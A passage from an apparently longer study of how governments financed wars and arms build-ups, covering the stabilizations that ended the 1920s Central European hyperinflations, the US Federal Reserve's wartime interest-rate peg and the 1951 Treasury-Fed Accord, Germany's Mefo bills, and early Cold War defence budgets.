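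A law of 14 November created the Austrian National Bank, which opened on 1 January 1923. It could lend to the government only against an equal amount of gold or foreign assets. The government promised to dismiss 100,000 state employees in stages, raised the prices that state enterprises charged, and introduced new taxes. With prices stable, taxes no longer lost value before the government collected them, and receipts in the first nine months of 1923 were 24 percent above the League's target. The overall deficit fell from 158 million schillings in 1923 to 13 million in 1924.

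Hungary followed the same plan a year and a half later. On 21 February 1924 the Reparation Commission agreed to release its claim on all of the Hungarian government's resources so that Hungary could pledge them for a loan. Prices levelled off in March. A law of 26 April set up the Hungarian National Bank, which opened on 24 June and could lend to the government only against gold or foreign bills. In July Hungary borrowed 250 million gold crowns abroad, pledging its customs duties, sugar taxes, and salt and tobacco monopolies. It also cut spending, collected more tax and accepted a League commissioner-general. The government's preliminary accounts show a small surplus for the second half of 1924.

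In both countries prices stopped rising before the new bank had opened or the main loan had arrived, which is good evidence that expectations mattered. This timing also makes it hard to tell which of the promised measures people were responding to, since the League offered them as a package.

### The Rentenmark

Germany's inflation grew out of war debts, reparations and the struggle over the Ruhr. Efforts to stop it began with a decree of 15 October 1923, which founded the Rentenbank to issue a new currency, the Rentenmark. Each Rentenmark was worth one trillion paper marks, and the notes were backed by claims on industry and agriculture. The bank could issue no more than 3.2 billion Rentenmarks, of which no more than 1.2 billion could go to the government. The government would receive its share only once and had to use part of it to pay off short-term debt.

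These limits would have meant little if the government could still have sold treasury bills to the old central bank, the Reichsbank. The Reichsbank stopped discounting these bills on 15 November, the day the Rentenmark was introduced. Dornbusch and Fischer add that the reform required the Reichsbank to back 30 percent of its own notes with gold and restricted the emergency money that towns and firms had been printing.

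The 1.2 billion limit on lending to the government was tight, since it would have covered less than four months of deficits at December's rate of 335 million gold marks. The government tested the limit that month, and the bank's managers held to it. Sargent attributes the success to this restriction. He regards the new currency unit as cosmetic, citing the mathematician David Hilbert's remark that "one cannot solve a problem by changing the name of the independent variable."

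The budget changed just as fast. A decree of 27 October ordered the number of government employees cut by a quarter. The railways dismissed 120,000 people in 1923 and 60,000 more in 1924, and the post office dismissed 65,000. The government fixed taxes in gold and made taxpayers pay in advance. By January 1924 it had a surplus of 124 million gold marks. The Allies suspended reparations for a time, and the Dawes Plan brought a large foreign loan later that year.

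Dornbusch's *Stopping Hyperinflation* describes the German stabilization as diffuse and accidental, and argues that exchange-rate and interest-rate policy made the budget measures credible. Between 14 and 20 November the authorities let the dollar rise from 1.26 trillion to 4.2 trillion paper marks before they fixed the rate. This cut the gold value of the old notes so far that the Reichsbank's reserves came close to covering them all. At the end of December borrowers were still paying more than half a percent a day in interest. When confidence slipped in April 1924, the Reichsbank restricted credit sharply.

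Dornbusch's account explains how the government got through the first months, when nobody could be sure the reform would last. It does not replace the budget as an explanation, as the Reichsbank's failure to hold the mark in the spring of 1923 shows.

### Poland without a League loan

Poland owed no reparations, but it had to build a state from parts of three empires while fighting over most of its borders. It inherited four incompatible tax systems. In April 1919 the finance minister asked visitors from the city of Kalisz about a wealth levy that parliament had authorized three months earlier, and they had never heard of it. Don-Siemion (2024) recounts the episode in *Hyperinflation and Stabilisation in Poland, 1919-1927* to show how little of the country the tax office could reach.

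Poland's parliament put taxes on a gold basis in November 1923. Early in January 1924 it let the government of Władysław Grabski, who was both prime minister and finance minister, make economic law by decree for six months. Grabski appointed a commissioner to find savings, sold a dollar loan to Polish savers, and in February stopped financing deficits with new money. He raised direct taxes in February and March and added a property tax in April. The Bank of Poland replaced the state's note-issuing office that month. Private shareholders owned nearly all of the bank, and it could lend the government at most 50 million zlotys, less than 2 percent of the year's budget. A new currency, the zloty, replaced the Polish mark at a rate of 1.8 million marks to one zloty.

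Most of the improvement in Poland's budget came from taxes, without mass dismissals on the German scale. It is unclear whether the budget balanced. Sargent's table shows a surplus of 74 million zlotys for 1924, while Don-Siemion reports a deficit of 324 million. The deficit fits better with what followed. The law stopped the treasury from borrowing freely from the central bank but let it mint coins, so it used them to pay civil servants and other bills. Coins grew from 16 percent of the money supply in June 1924 to 53 percent in December 1925. The Bank of Poland gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1925, and the dollar rose from 5.18 zlotys to 8.90 before the currency stabilized in 1926. A foreign loan followed in 1927.

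Using daily exchange rates from the London *Times*, Don-Siemion identifies two earlier Polish stabilizations, in 1921 and 1922, which lasted up to eight months. Don-Siemion attributes their failure to the cost of the conflicts over Upper Silesia and the Lithuanian border, which overwhelmed the new state's budget. Earlier writers had blamed quarrels over which social class should pay. All the stabilizations that ended hyperinflation came after the government had stopped paying for a war or an occupation. This suggests that a government can hardly promise to stop printing money while it believes it is fighting for survival.

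### The country that avoided it

Czechoslovakia acted first. Its parliament met in secret on 25 February 1919, and the government then closed the borders for nearly two weeks while officials stamped the old Austro-Hungarian banknotes inside the country. They kept some of the notes as a forced loan. A law of 10 April limited unbacked notes to about 7 billion crowns. Finance minister Alois Rašín also imposed a levy on property, which had raised about 11 billion crowns by 1925. The deficit in 1920 was 3 percent of spending, and wholesale prices fell by 40 percent during 1922.

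Czechoslovakia is an imperfect control case because it had advantages its neighbours lacked. It held much of the old empire's best industrial territory and paid no reparations. James (2024), in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, adds that it could make an unpopular minority bear the burden. The state took 28 percent of the country's land from 1,730 owners, often German-speaking aristocrats, and sold most of it to smallholders. Poland was also new and free of reparations, but it had suffered far more destruction and was at war with Soviet Russia until 1920. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of Rašín's policy from that of his circumstances. Even in Czechoslovakia the taxes were unpopular, and an assassin killed Rašín in 1923.

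### Why money kept growing

The money supply kept growing fast after prices stopped rising. Austria's banknote circulation increased sixfold between August 1922 and December 1924, Poland's grew more than threefold during 1924, and the liabilities of Hungary's central bank grew threefold in ten months. Many people at the time thought this contradicted the theory that more money means higher prices.

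Sargent's explanation depends on what the central bank received for its notes. During the inflations it had mostly bought treasury bills, which the government could repay only by printing more money. Afterwards it bought gold, foreign currency and the short-term bills of private firms. When the bank issues notes to buy dollars, it gains an asset of equal value, which it can later sell to buy the notes back. Austria's figures for 1923 fit this explanation closely. Notes in circulation rose by 3.0 trillion crowns and the bank's gold and foreign currency by 2.8 trillion, while its holdings of treasury bills barely changed. Austrians were exchanging their hoarded foreign money for crowns at the bank.

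The assets on the bank's books cannot explain why Austrian prices fell in the last months of 1922. On Dornbusch and Fischer's figures, government paper accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth in notes between the end of September and the end of December. The public may have come to expect that taxes and the League loan would pay off the government's bills, which is a broader form of Sargent's argument. Another possible explanation is that people wanted to hold more money once they expected less inflation. In Cagan's formula for the demand for money, with α equal to 5 as in the earlier example, a drop in expected inflation from 36 percent a month to zero makes people want to hold six times as much real money. Sargent considers this explanation in a note but finds it hard to accept, because money grew over many months and people would have had to learn very slowly that the inflation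 was over.

On either explanation, the extra money was harmless only because people believed governments had stopped printing money to cover deficits. Dornbusch and Fischer, who also examined the Israeli plan of 1985, conclude that strictly limiting money growth during a stabilization would cause a serious recession.

### Unemployment

Sargent compared the job losses with the American estimate and found them minor. Wicker (1986), in *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, tested this by constructing monthly unemployment rates for the years before and after stabilization. He found that unemployment peaked at just under 13 percent in Poland, 12 percent or more in Hungary and 7 percent in Austria. Sargent's own tables had already shown a rise in Austrian unemployment, with the number of people on relief increasing from 83,000 in December 1922 to 167,000 in March 1923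 before falling to 76,000 by November.

In Germany, by contrast, most of the increase in unemployment came while prices were still soaring, so the stabilization can hardly have caused it. Unemployment among trade union members was 9.9 percent in September 1923, 23.4 percent in November, 26.5 percent in January 1924 and 10.4 percent in April.

Wicker's figures show that stopping an inflation is not painless, but they are consistent with Sargent's narrower point that the lost output cannot be a fixed amount for each point of inflation. At $220 billion a point, lowering American inflation by 12 points would have meant losing more than a year's output. These countries stopped inflation of 50 percent a month or more with a far smaller loss. Some of the unemployment also came from new borders and lost markets, though Sargent admits that he could not measure how much.

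### Reparations, loans and collapsed states

The economist Marshall Steinbaum makes a more fundamental criticism, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* in January 2015. He sees the four inflations as one, caused by peace treaties that stripped the defeated countries of industry and imposed debts they could not pay. He argues that the change of regime that mattered was the diplomatic one, in which Britain and the United States overruled France and dropped the harshest demands, although the independent central banks got the credit.

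The order of events in Hungary supports Steinbaum's argument, since prices levelled off within weeks of the Reparation Commission's decision and before the central bank law. Poland fits his argument less well, because it had a hyperinflation without owing reparations and stopped it without a League loan. Brad DeLong, the economist who posted the excerpts, gives what seems the best answer. Relief from reparations made it possible to balance the budget, but a government also needed rules to stop it from printing money it no longer needed. Sargent's study is compatible with this, since he counted reparations among the main causes of the German deficits. James thinks readers missed the most obvious result of Sargent's "laboratory", which was that the hyperinflations could not be stopped without outside intervention. That is true of Austria and Hungary and partly true of Germany, and Poland's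 first attempt to stabilize without such help did not last.

Steinbaum also argues that these cases teach nothing about ordinary inflation, because hyperinflation happens when a state collapses or nearly does. Sargent had anticipated this objection, arguing that extreme events make the underlying forces easier to see. The states also collapsed less completely than Steinbaum suggests. Don-Siemion notes that the German, Austrian and Hungarian civil administrations kept working throughout. Lopez and Mitchener (2018), in *Uncertainty and Hyperinflation*, find that many European countries had deficits and debts large enough for hyperinflation after the war, and that uncertainty about economic policy helped push these four into it.

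Steinbaum's argument about the economic harm of stopping inflation is stronger. In Vienna people asked every afternoon how the crown had closed in Zurich, and domestic prices followed the exchange rate, so they could stop rising as soon as it stabilized. Where unions and firms have signed wage agreements for several years ahead, expecting prices to rise, a sudden stop would leave many employers with wages they cannot afford. The four cases are therefore a poor guide to how much harm ending a small fiscal inflation would do, although they are a good guide to what ends a large one.

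### What it cost in self-government

Austria and Hungary gave up part of their control over public money. The commissioners-general in Vienna and Budapest answered to the League of Nations and were there to ensure that elected governments kept their promises on budgets and central banking. Austria's government also had to take emergency powers to carry out the budget reform. Hungary pledged specific taxes to foreign lenders. It also tied its currency to sterling, which Britain had made a condition of taking part in the loan. The first agreement in each package affirmed the country's independence, which in Austria's case people at home and abroad had begun to doubt.

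Germany kept foreign supervisors out of its first steps, but the government took those steps by decree under the October enabling act. Deputies did not vote on the Rentenbank or the dismissals.

Grabski wanted Poland to recover on its own and refused loans that came with political conditions. When the League offered a large one in February 1925, the government turned it down. The zloty began to fall that summer, and Grabski resigned in November. His successors cut pensions by 35 percent and laid off 25,000 railway workers. By May 1926 the budget was in surplus, but that month Marshal Józef Piłsudski marched on Warsaw and took power. For years afterward, he presented his rule as the cure for parliament's economic chaos.

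## American war finance and the pegged interest rate, 1917–1951

US federal spending rose from 9 percent of GDP in 1940 to 44 percent in 1945, the largest surge in the country's history. Extra taxes covered less than a third of the war's cost. From 1942 the Federal Reserve bought as much government debt as it took to keep interest rates low, much as the Reichsbank had bought the German government's bills a generation earlier. Yet American consumer prices rose by only 73 percent between 1939 and 1948.

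### Who paid for the two world wars

In *Financing Big US Federal Expenditures Surges*, Hall and Sargent work out who paid for each war. They start from the budget identity and express every item in it as a share of GDP. They use each item's average over the five years before the war to estimate what it would have been in peacetime, then add up the differences from that average over the course of the war.

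They also adjust the official accounts. They leave out bonds that the Fed and other government agencies hold, since the government owes that money to itself. They value the remaining debt at market prices, and they count as interest what bondholders earned, including gains and losses in the market value of their bonds.

| | First World War (April 1917 to November 1918) | Second World War (December 1941 to August 1945) |
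|---|---|---|
| Total cost (% of one year's GDP) | 37 | 118 |
| Share paid by taxes | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Share paid by interest-bearing debt | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| Share paid by new money | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| Growth, inflation and other items | −2.0% | 13.7% |

Growth and inflation count as sources of finance because they shrink old debt relative to GDP. Each source's share depends on the dates chosen for the war. Counting the Second World War from September 1939 raises the tax share to 38.5 percent.

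By a similar measure, British taxpayers paid almost as large a share of their country's costs in the First World War. The figures for money creation understate the Fed's part in war finance because Hall and Sargent count only money that the Fed created. When a commercial bank bought war bonds by creating a deposit, they count the purchase as borrowing from a private lender.

*Three World Wars* applies the same method to the Covid-19 pandemic. The government spent an extra 21 percent of a year's GDP on the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and the Fed bought private assets worth another 6 percent. Extra taxes paid for only 3.5 percent of the total. New money paid for 92 percent if the interest-bearing deposits that banks keep at the Fed count as money. If they count as debt, new money paid for 18.5 percent and borrowing for 67 percent. Meissner, in *Comments on "Three World Wars"*, questions the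 comparison with war because both world wars brought a production boom. Higher taxes would probably have made the pandemic slump worse, so the low tax share is weaker evidence of reluctance to tax than it would be in a war.

### Liberty bonds

Eighteen days after declaring war in April 1917, Congress authorized $5 billion of borrowing and capped the interest rate at 3.5 percent. Long-term government rates had averaged about 4.7 percent the year before (Rockoff 2015, *War and Inflation in the United States*). The Treasury named the bonds Liberty bonds and sold them with rallies, film stars and appeals to patriotism.

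The Fed helped finance the war by lending to commercial banks at interest rates below the yield on the government bonds they put up as collateral. The banks could then lend to their customers, who used the money to buy more bonds. The Fed bought only 1.5 percent of the war debt outright, but it held up to roughly another 10 percent as collateral. The currency and bank reserves it supplied grew by 76 percent between 1916 and 1920, and consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920.

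After the armistice the Treasury wanted the cheap lending to continue, and the Fed complied for more than a year because it feared losing some of its powers in a confrontation. In January 1920, with inflation continuing and gold leaving the country, the Fed raised its lending rate to 6 percent. By June, Liberty bonds with a face value of $100 were selling for $85 to $91. Many small investors had borrowed to buy them. Hall and Sargent estimate that federal bondholders' cumulative loss was nearly 50 percent after inflation.

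Prices then fell in the depression of 1920–21, and investors who kept their bonds recovered much of the loss. Over the 15 years after the war, federal bonds earned an average real return of 5.5 percent a year. This pattern of losses and gains resembles the insurance contract in Lucas and Stokey's model, but many buyers had not understood that their bonds worked this way. Hall and Sargent cite a study by Eric Hilt and Wendy Rahn, who found that counties that had bought more Liberty bonds turned against the governing Democrats after the war. Harry Truman, then an army captain, was one of the disappointed buyers.

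### The peg

In June 1941, six months before the United States entered World War II, the Fed's research director, Emanuel Goldenweiser, proposed fixing the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5 percent for the whole emergency. He argued that investors would gain nothing by waiting to buy if they knew the rate would not rise. The Treasury also wanted to spare small savers another loss like the one in 1920.

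By mid-1942 the government had a fixed pattern of rates on its debt: ⅜ percent on three-month Treasury bills, ⅞ percent on one-year securities, 2 percent on ten-year bonds and 2½ percent on the longest bonds (Liberty Street Economics, *How the Fed Managed the Treasury Yield Curve in the 1940s*, 2020). The Fed promised to buy and sell bills at exactly ⅜ percent, so that rate was a true peg. The longer rates were ceilings, which the Fed defended by buying bonds whenever yields were about to rise above them.

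Long-term bonds normally pay more than bills partly because their prices can fall. Once the Fed prevented such falls, a bond was about as safe as a bill and paid up to two percentage points more. Bondholders could also profit by selling before maturity, because the pegged yields were lower for shorter maturities. An investor who bought a 16-year bond at its pegged rate of 2¼ percent and kept it for six years would then hold a ten-year bond. Since ten-year bonds yielded 2 percent, it would sell for about $102 per $100 of face value. Investors therefore bought bonds and sold their bills to the Fed, which by late 1945 owned 75 percent of all the bills outstanding.

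The selling began only in 1943, a year after the peg. *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951* (2021) traces the delay to the Fed's promise to exchange bills for cash on demand. Banks were holding reserves beyond what the law required, and this excess earned nothing. The promise let them put the money into bills, earn ⅜ percent and still get it back whenever they needed it. Between December 1941 and June 1943, banks in the Federal Reserve System reduced their excess reserves by $1.9 billion and added $4.8 billion of bills. By then the big New York banks had almost no excess reserves left.

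The peg took away the Fed's control over the money stock. To maintain it, the Fed had to buy any government securities offered at the pegged price, and it paid for them by crediting banks with new reserves. Each dollar of reserves let banks create several dollars of deposits. The Fed's holdings of government securities grew from $2.25 billion at the end of 1941 to $24.3 billion at the end of 1945, and the total money stock doubled. The Cleveland Fed's *The Fed's Yield Curve Control Policy* (2016) concludes that the Fed "effectively abdicated its responsibility for monetary policy", which amounts to fiscal dominance.

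Toma (1992), in *Interest Rate Controls*, defends the arrangement. He interprets the ceiling on long-term rates as a commitment to low long-run inflation, and argues that the low rate on bills did little harm because it applied only to three-month debt. Such a commitment may help explain why people were willing to lend for 25 years at 2½ percent. Many Americans also expected prices to fall after the war, as they had after earlier ones. But the commitment failed savers. In 1951 a portfolio of government bonds bought in 1939 was worth only 70 percent of its original value in real terms, even with all interest reinvested.

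### Taxes, controls and delayed inflation

Federal revenue rose from 6 percent of GDP in 1940 to 20 percent in 1945. Much of the increase came from the income tax, a source Helfferich had lacked in Germany in 1915. Few Americans had paid it before the war, but Congress lowered the exemptions in 1942 so that most workers owed it, and from July 1943 employers withheld it from wages. Withholding brought in the money as people earned it instead of the following year, so inflation had less time to erode its value (the Olivera-Tanzi effect).

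The remaining gap in 1945 was almost a quarter of GDP. Price controls and rationing helped the government borrow this amount. People with good wages had little to spend them on and could not invest abroad. Employers ran payroll savings plans, and neighbours expected one another to buy bonds. Between May 1941 and January 1946, more than 85 million people, in a country of 140 million, bought savings bonds worth $54.7 billion. Owners could not sell these bonds to anyone else, but the Treasury would redeem them at any time at prices fixed in advance, so buyers could not lose money in dollar terms.

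The controls both hid and delayed inflation. The official cost of living rose by 30 percent between 1939 and 1945, and by another 33 percent between 1945 and 1948. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's price index, which Rockoff reprints, allows for the controls. It rose by 57 percent during the war years and by only 16 percent in the three years after. After the government lifted most controls in 1946, official prices rose by 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947 and by 9.5 percent the next year. They fell slightly in 1949.

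The inflation stopped while the ceiling on long-term rates was still in place. The main reason is probably that the government ran primary surpluses after the war, of 3.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1947 and 6.3 percent in fiscal 1948, so it no longer needed the Fed to finance new spending. Many people also expected the Depression to return and were content to hold safe bonds at low rates. Currency and bank reserves grew by only 10 percent between 1945 and 1948. The German republic had started from a similar position in 1918 but kept running deficits.

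The Fed began to loosen the peg in July 1947, when it stopped buying bills at ⅜ percent. Bill rates rose to nearly 1 percent by December, and investors who had preferred bonds now wanted bills. The Fed still had to buy whatever bonds investors wanted to sell to keep long-term rates under the ceiling, and over the next 18 months it bought $10 billion of them while reducing its holdings of bills by $9 billion.

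### Korea and the Accord

The Korean War began in June 1950. Two months later the Fed's policy committee raised short-term rates without the consent of the Treasury secretary, John Snyder. Snyder responded by announcing a large sale of 13-month notes at the old rate. The Fed bought the notes at that rate so that the sale would not fail, but sold its other short-term securities at lower prices, which pushed market rates up anyway. It still promised to defend the 2½ percent ceiling on long-term bond yields.

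That promise became harder to keep in late November, when a Chinese offensive drove American forces back. Consumers remembered wartime shortages and rushed to buy durable goods. From December to February, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 percent. Insurance companies feared that bond prices would fall, so they had good reason to sell while the Fed was still buying. Every bond the Fed bought gave banks more reserves to lend.

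Truman, now president, wanted the Fed to promise publicly to hold the ceiling. Hetzel and Leach recount in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord* that he feared a world war and wanted to fix the cost of financing the deficits it would bring. He also thought it immoral to let war bonds lose value after patriotic citizens had bought them. He wrote to the Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, that a collapse in bond prices "is exactly what Mr. Stalin wants." He thought the government should prevent inflation with higher taxes, which Congress was already raising to pay for the Korean War.

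Marriner Eccles, a former Fed chairman who still sat on its board, attacked the policy before Congress on 25 January 1951, saying that a central bank that had to buy bonds at a fixed price made the entire banking system "an engine of inflation." On 31 January Truman summoned the whole committee to the White House, which no president had done before, and told its members that the emergency was the greatest the country had ever faced. They made no commitment, but the next morning the White House announced that they had pledged to support government securities for as long as the emergency lasted.

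Eccles then gave the press the committee's own record of the meeting without consulting his colleagues, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. In Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022), Hetzel explains that the Treasury now knew Congress would not support it. Snyder went into hospital in mid-February and left the negotiations to an assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin. On 4 March the two agencies announced what became known as the Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord.

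The Accord ended the Fed's obligation to hold bond prices at a fixed level, but it did not free interest rates immediately. According to the Fed economist Edward Nelson, cited in Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important?*, the Fed agreed not to raise short-term rates at first and to go on managing long-term ones. It did not explicitly reject pegging until March 1953, nearly six years after it had first loosened the bill rate. By then long-term rates had risen from 2.6 percent in 1950 to about 3.2 percent. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy* finds that the Fed continued until mid-1975 to adjust its policy to help Treasury bond sales, at some cost to its own goals. Hoenig (2026), in *Should There Be a New Treasury–Fed Accord?*, testified to a House task force that was revisiting the Accord.

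### When governments turn to the printing press

Rockoff argues that American governments have created money on a large scale when they could not raise taxes further and could not borrow more without paying interest rates that the public thought unfair. New taxes take time to collect, and high taxes can turn voters against a war. Raising taxes also reassures lenders, so a government that can't raise them further soon faces higher interest rates too.

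People judge a fair rate largely by what the government paid before the war. A higher rate may suggest to voters that the government is overextended and to enemies that it is weak. Rockoff thinks the strongest motive for keeping rates low is an old hostility to moneylenders. People who accept a tax on excess wartime profits also dislike seeing lenders profit from the war. Inflation hurts lenders, and the public may blame it on greedy shopkeepers.

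American wars broadly fit this account. The government borrowed easily for the war with Mexico in the 1840s, and prices did not rise. It printed money in the Civil War and relied on the Fed in both world wars, and all three wars brought substantial inflation. Vietnam is a partial exception because it was a smaller war but still contributed to inflation, alongside domestic spending and a change in monetary policy.

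Interest rates are the best evidence. In 1917 Congress capped them below the pre-war norm, although it allowed higher rates on later loans. In 1942 officials kept rates close to those of the 1930s, which the Depression had made unusually low. Lenders could reasonably have asked for more by the standards of earlier decades. This suggests a government used to cheap borrowing may start creating money sooner than one used to paying 5 percent.

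Rockoff's claim about taxes is harder to test, because nobody can observe the highest tax that voters would have accepted. In the Second World War the government did not raise taxes to their limit before turning to the Fed. Goldenweiser proposed the fixed rate in 1941, before Congress had created the mass income tax, and Truman later said that wartime taxes had been too low. Rockoff allows for this, saying that officials continually weigh the political drawbacks of every method at once. Higher taxes still seem to have helped limit inflation. Prices rose no more than in the First World War, although the Second lasted much longer for the United States and cost three times as much relative to GDP. Rockoff attributes this partly to Pearl Harbor, which made tax increases easier to pass.

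During the Korean War, Truman wanted low interest rates but had little need to borrow, because revenue rose almost as much as spending. Spending went from about 13 to 19 percent of GDP between 1950 and 1953, and revenue from 13 to 18 percent. Rockoff thinks a surge in spending on the scale of the 1940s might have forced the government to borrow heavily and Truman to press the Fed harder. That is plausible, and it makes the Accord weak evidence that a central bank can refuse a government that cannot pay its bills any other way.

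### How the debt shrank

Federal debt held outside the government's own accounts fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Many economists have cited this as proof that a country can grow out of a large debt. Acalin and Ball (2023) tested this claim in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* by recalculating the debt year by year, first without primary surpluses and then without the low real interest rates that the peg and unexpected inflation had produced. For debt issued under the peg, they assumed the government would otherwise have paid the average real rates of 1952–61, which ranged from 1.7 percent on one-year debt to 2.7 percent on thirty-year debt.

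With both changes, the debt ratio would have fallen only to 74 percent. Their results divide the actual fall as follows.

| Cause | Fall in debt ratio, 1946–74 (percentage points of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Growth faster than normal interest rates | 32 |
| The peg and unexpected inflation | 28 |
| Primary surpluses | 17 |
| Combined effect of surpluses and low rates | 6 |
| Total | 83 |

Much of the gain from low real rates came early. In fiscal 1947 the real interest rate the government paid was about 13 percentage points below normal, on a debt roughly the size of the economy. Acalin and Ball could not separate the effect of the peg from that of unexpected inflation, because nobody had surveyed wartime investors about their expectations. They also left out other forms of financial repression, such as caps on deposit rates, so repression may have contributed more than their figures show.

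Hall and Sargent give inflation a larger role. Privately held debt, the measure they use, fell from 90 percent of GDP in 1945 to 36 percent in 1960. Inflation took 39 points off the ratio, growth 16 and primary surpluses 13, while returns to bondholders added 14. But they count all inflation, including any that interest payments compensated for. Subtracting the returns to bondholders from the inflation figure leaves about 25 points, which is close to Acalin and Ball's estimate for the peg and unexpected inflation, though the two studies cover different periods.

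Savers therefore paid for part of the Second World War after it had ended. Federal bonds lost an average of 1.4 percent a year in real terms over the 15 years after 1945, whereas they had gained real value after the First World War.

Hall and Sargent think the government would find it harder to impose such losses on private investors today. In the 1940s the public held mostly long-term bonds and the Fed held mostly bills. By 2021 the Fed held more of the long-term debt, and private investors, who were free to move their money abroad, held more of the short-term debt. A similar inflation would now do more damage to the Fed and the Social Security trust fund.

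## Paying for arms races: German rearmament and the Cold War

Every inflation described so far came during a war or in the years after one. A race for AI might never become a war, and some states have armed for years at great expense without fighting a general war. Germany did so from 1933 to 1939, and the United States and the Soviet Union for four decades. None of the three had hyperinflation while arming. But Germany and the Soviet Union held prices fixed while the money supply grew, which only postponed inflation.

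### The Mefo bill

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, when about six million Germans were out of work, and he wanted to rearm at once. The historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts armaments spending at 1 percent of GDP in 1933 and 20 percent in 1938. The Treaty of Versailles banned most of the weapons, so the government could not put them in the budget. It could also borrow very little from the Reichsbank, under a law that dated from the stabilization after the hyperinflation.

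Hjalmar Schacht, whom Hitler appointed president of the Reichsbank in 1933, found a way around both obstacles. Haas, Reimer and colleagues describe it in *The Mefo Operation* as camouflaged government borrowing. Five large industrial companies set up the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo. It had capital of 1 million marks, and staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it.

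Suppose an arms maker delivered guns worth 1 million marks. It drew up a bill ordering Mefo to pay that sum in three months, and Mefo became the debtor by signing it. The arms maker could keep the bill and earn interest, or sell it to a commercial bank for slightly less than its face value. The bank could then sell it to the Reichsbank, which paid with new money. The parties renewed the bill every three months, for up to five years.

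The Reichsbank could buy these bills because its rules let it discount short-term trade bills signed by at least two solvent parties. The arms maker was one party and Mefo was officially the other. Mefo had too little capital to cover such debts, but the Reich guaranteed them. On paper, one private firm owed another for goods, so the debt did not appear in the Reich's budget. The Reichsbank also left the bills out of its published statements.

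Prosecutors described the scheme at the Nuremberg trial in November 1945 (transcript in PHDN, 1945). They counted 12 billion marks of bills by 1 April 1938, when the government stopped issuing them because it no longer needed to hide its rearmament. That was about twice the value of all Reichsbank notes then in circulation. The prosecutors called the bills a constant threat of inflation because holders could present them to the Reichsbank at any time, and it would have had to issue currency to buy them. Schacht also used the bank deposits of foreigners and of the regime's political opponents, as he told Hitler in a memorandum of May 1935.

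The bills mattered most in the early years. They paid for about half of all weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936, according to the archive German History in Documents and Images. Moorhouse says they provided around half of the money for the whole programme, but he also puts its total cost at more than 60 billion marks, and the 12 billion marks raised through the bills is less than a fifth of that. Taxes, ordinary bonds and other short-term debt paid for the rest.

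Haas and colleagues divide the scheme into three stages. Until February 1936 it was covert monetary financing. For the next two years the bills served as "shadow money", an asset that private holders treat as nearly as good as cash. From April 1938 the aim was to consolidate the debt and then to finance the war. Schacht had expected the Reich to redeem the bills from higher tax revenue once the economy recovered. Instead the Reichsbank ended up with the bills and still held them when the German state collapsed in May 1945.

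### The price freeze and the directors' warning

Monetary financing did little to raise prices at first, because idle workers and factories could meet the new demand. By 1936 the economy was close to full employment, and further spending would normally have driven prices up. On 26 November 1936 a decree banned almost all price increases above mid-October levels, and a price commissioner decided on exceptions. The government already controlled wages, imports and foreign exchange.

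During rearmament, Germans earned more than they could spend. They put much of the difference into savings banks and insurance policies, and the banks and insurers used the money to buy government debt. This was financial repression, and most savers did not need to know they were lending to the Reich. The official cost of living rose only about 7 percent between 1933 and 1939, but the index did not record shortages or the declining quality of many goods.

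On 7 January 1939 Schacht and the Reichsbank's seven other directors warned Hitler in a joint letter that unlimited government spending was undermining the currency and, despite sharply higher taxes, bringing the state close to bankruptcy. They argued that no central bank could keep money stable against such a policy, and asked that the government spend no more than taxes and genuine savings could cover.

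Hitler dismissed Schacht on 20 January and replaced him with the economics minister, Walther Funk. Most of the other directors also lost their posts. A law of February 1937 had already placed the bank's directorate under Hitler, and a new Reichsbank law of 15 June 1939 let him decide how much the bank lent to the Reich. The new law removed the limits on lending that Germany had adopted after its hyperinflation, less than three months before the war began.

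Schacht had spent years helping to get around those limits. By the time he gave his warning, the regime had put most of its arms industry to work and found other ways to borrow, so he had little bargaining power left. The excess money remained until June 1948, when a currency reform in the western occupation zones wiped out more than nine-tenths of most bank balances.

### NSC-68 and the American build-up

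In January 1950 President Truman proposed total spending of $42.4 billion for the next fiscal year, slightly below the current year's figure (Truman Library 1950). But in the previous few months the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and Mao Zedong's Communists had won the Chinese civil war.

On 7 April, a group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent Truman a secret report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. It warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and argued that the United States therefore needed much larger forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) describes the report as perhaps the most important milestone in post-war American defence planning. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that its purpose was to bludgeon the minds of senior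 officials into a decision. The report gave no total cost, but its recommendations, printed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War*, include finding the money by cutting other federal programmes and raising taxes.

Truman approved the programme only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June. The war made the build-up politically possible, but much of the money went to forces in Europe and the United States. The following figures, for fiscal years ending in June, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars*.

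| Fiscal year | Military spending (% of GDP) | Tax revenue (% of GDP) | Non-military spending, without interest (% of GDP) | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 1951 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 1952 | 13.2 | 19.0 | 4.9 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| 1953 | 14.1 | 18.6 | 4.9 | −1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1955 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 5.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

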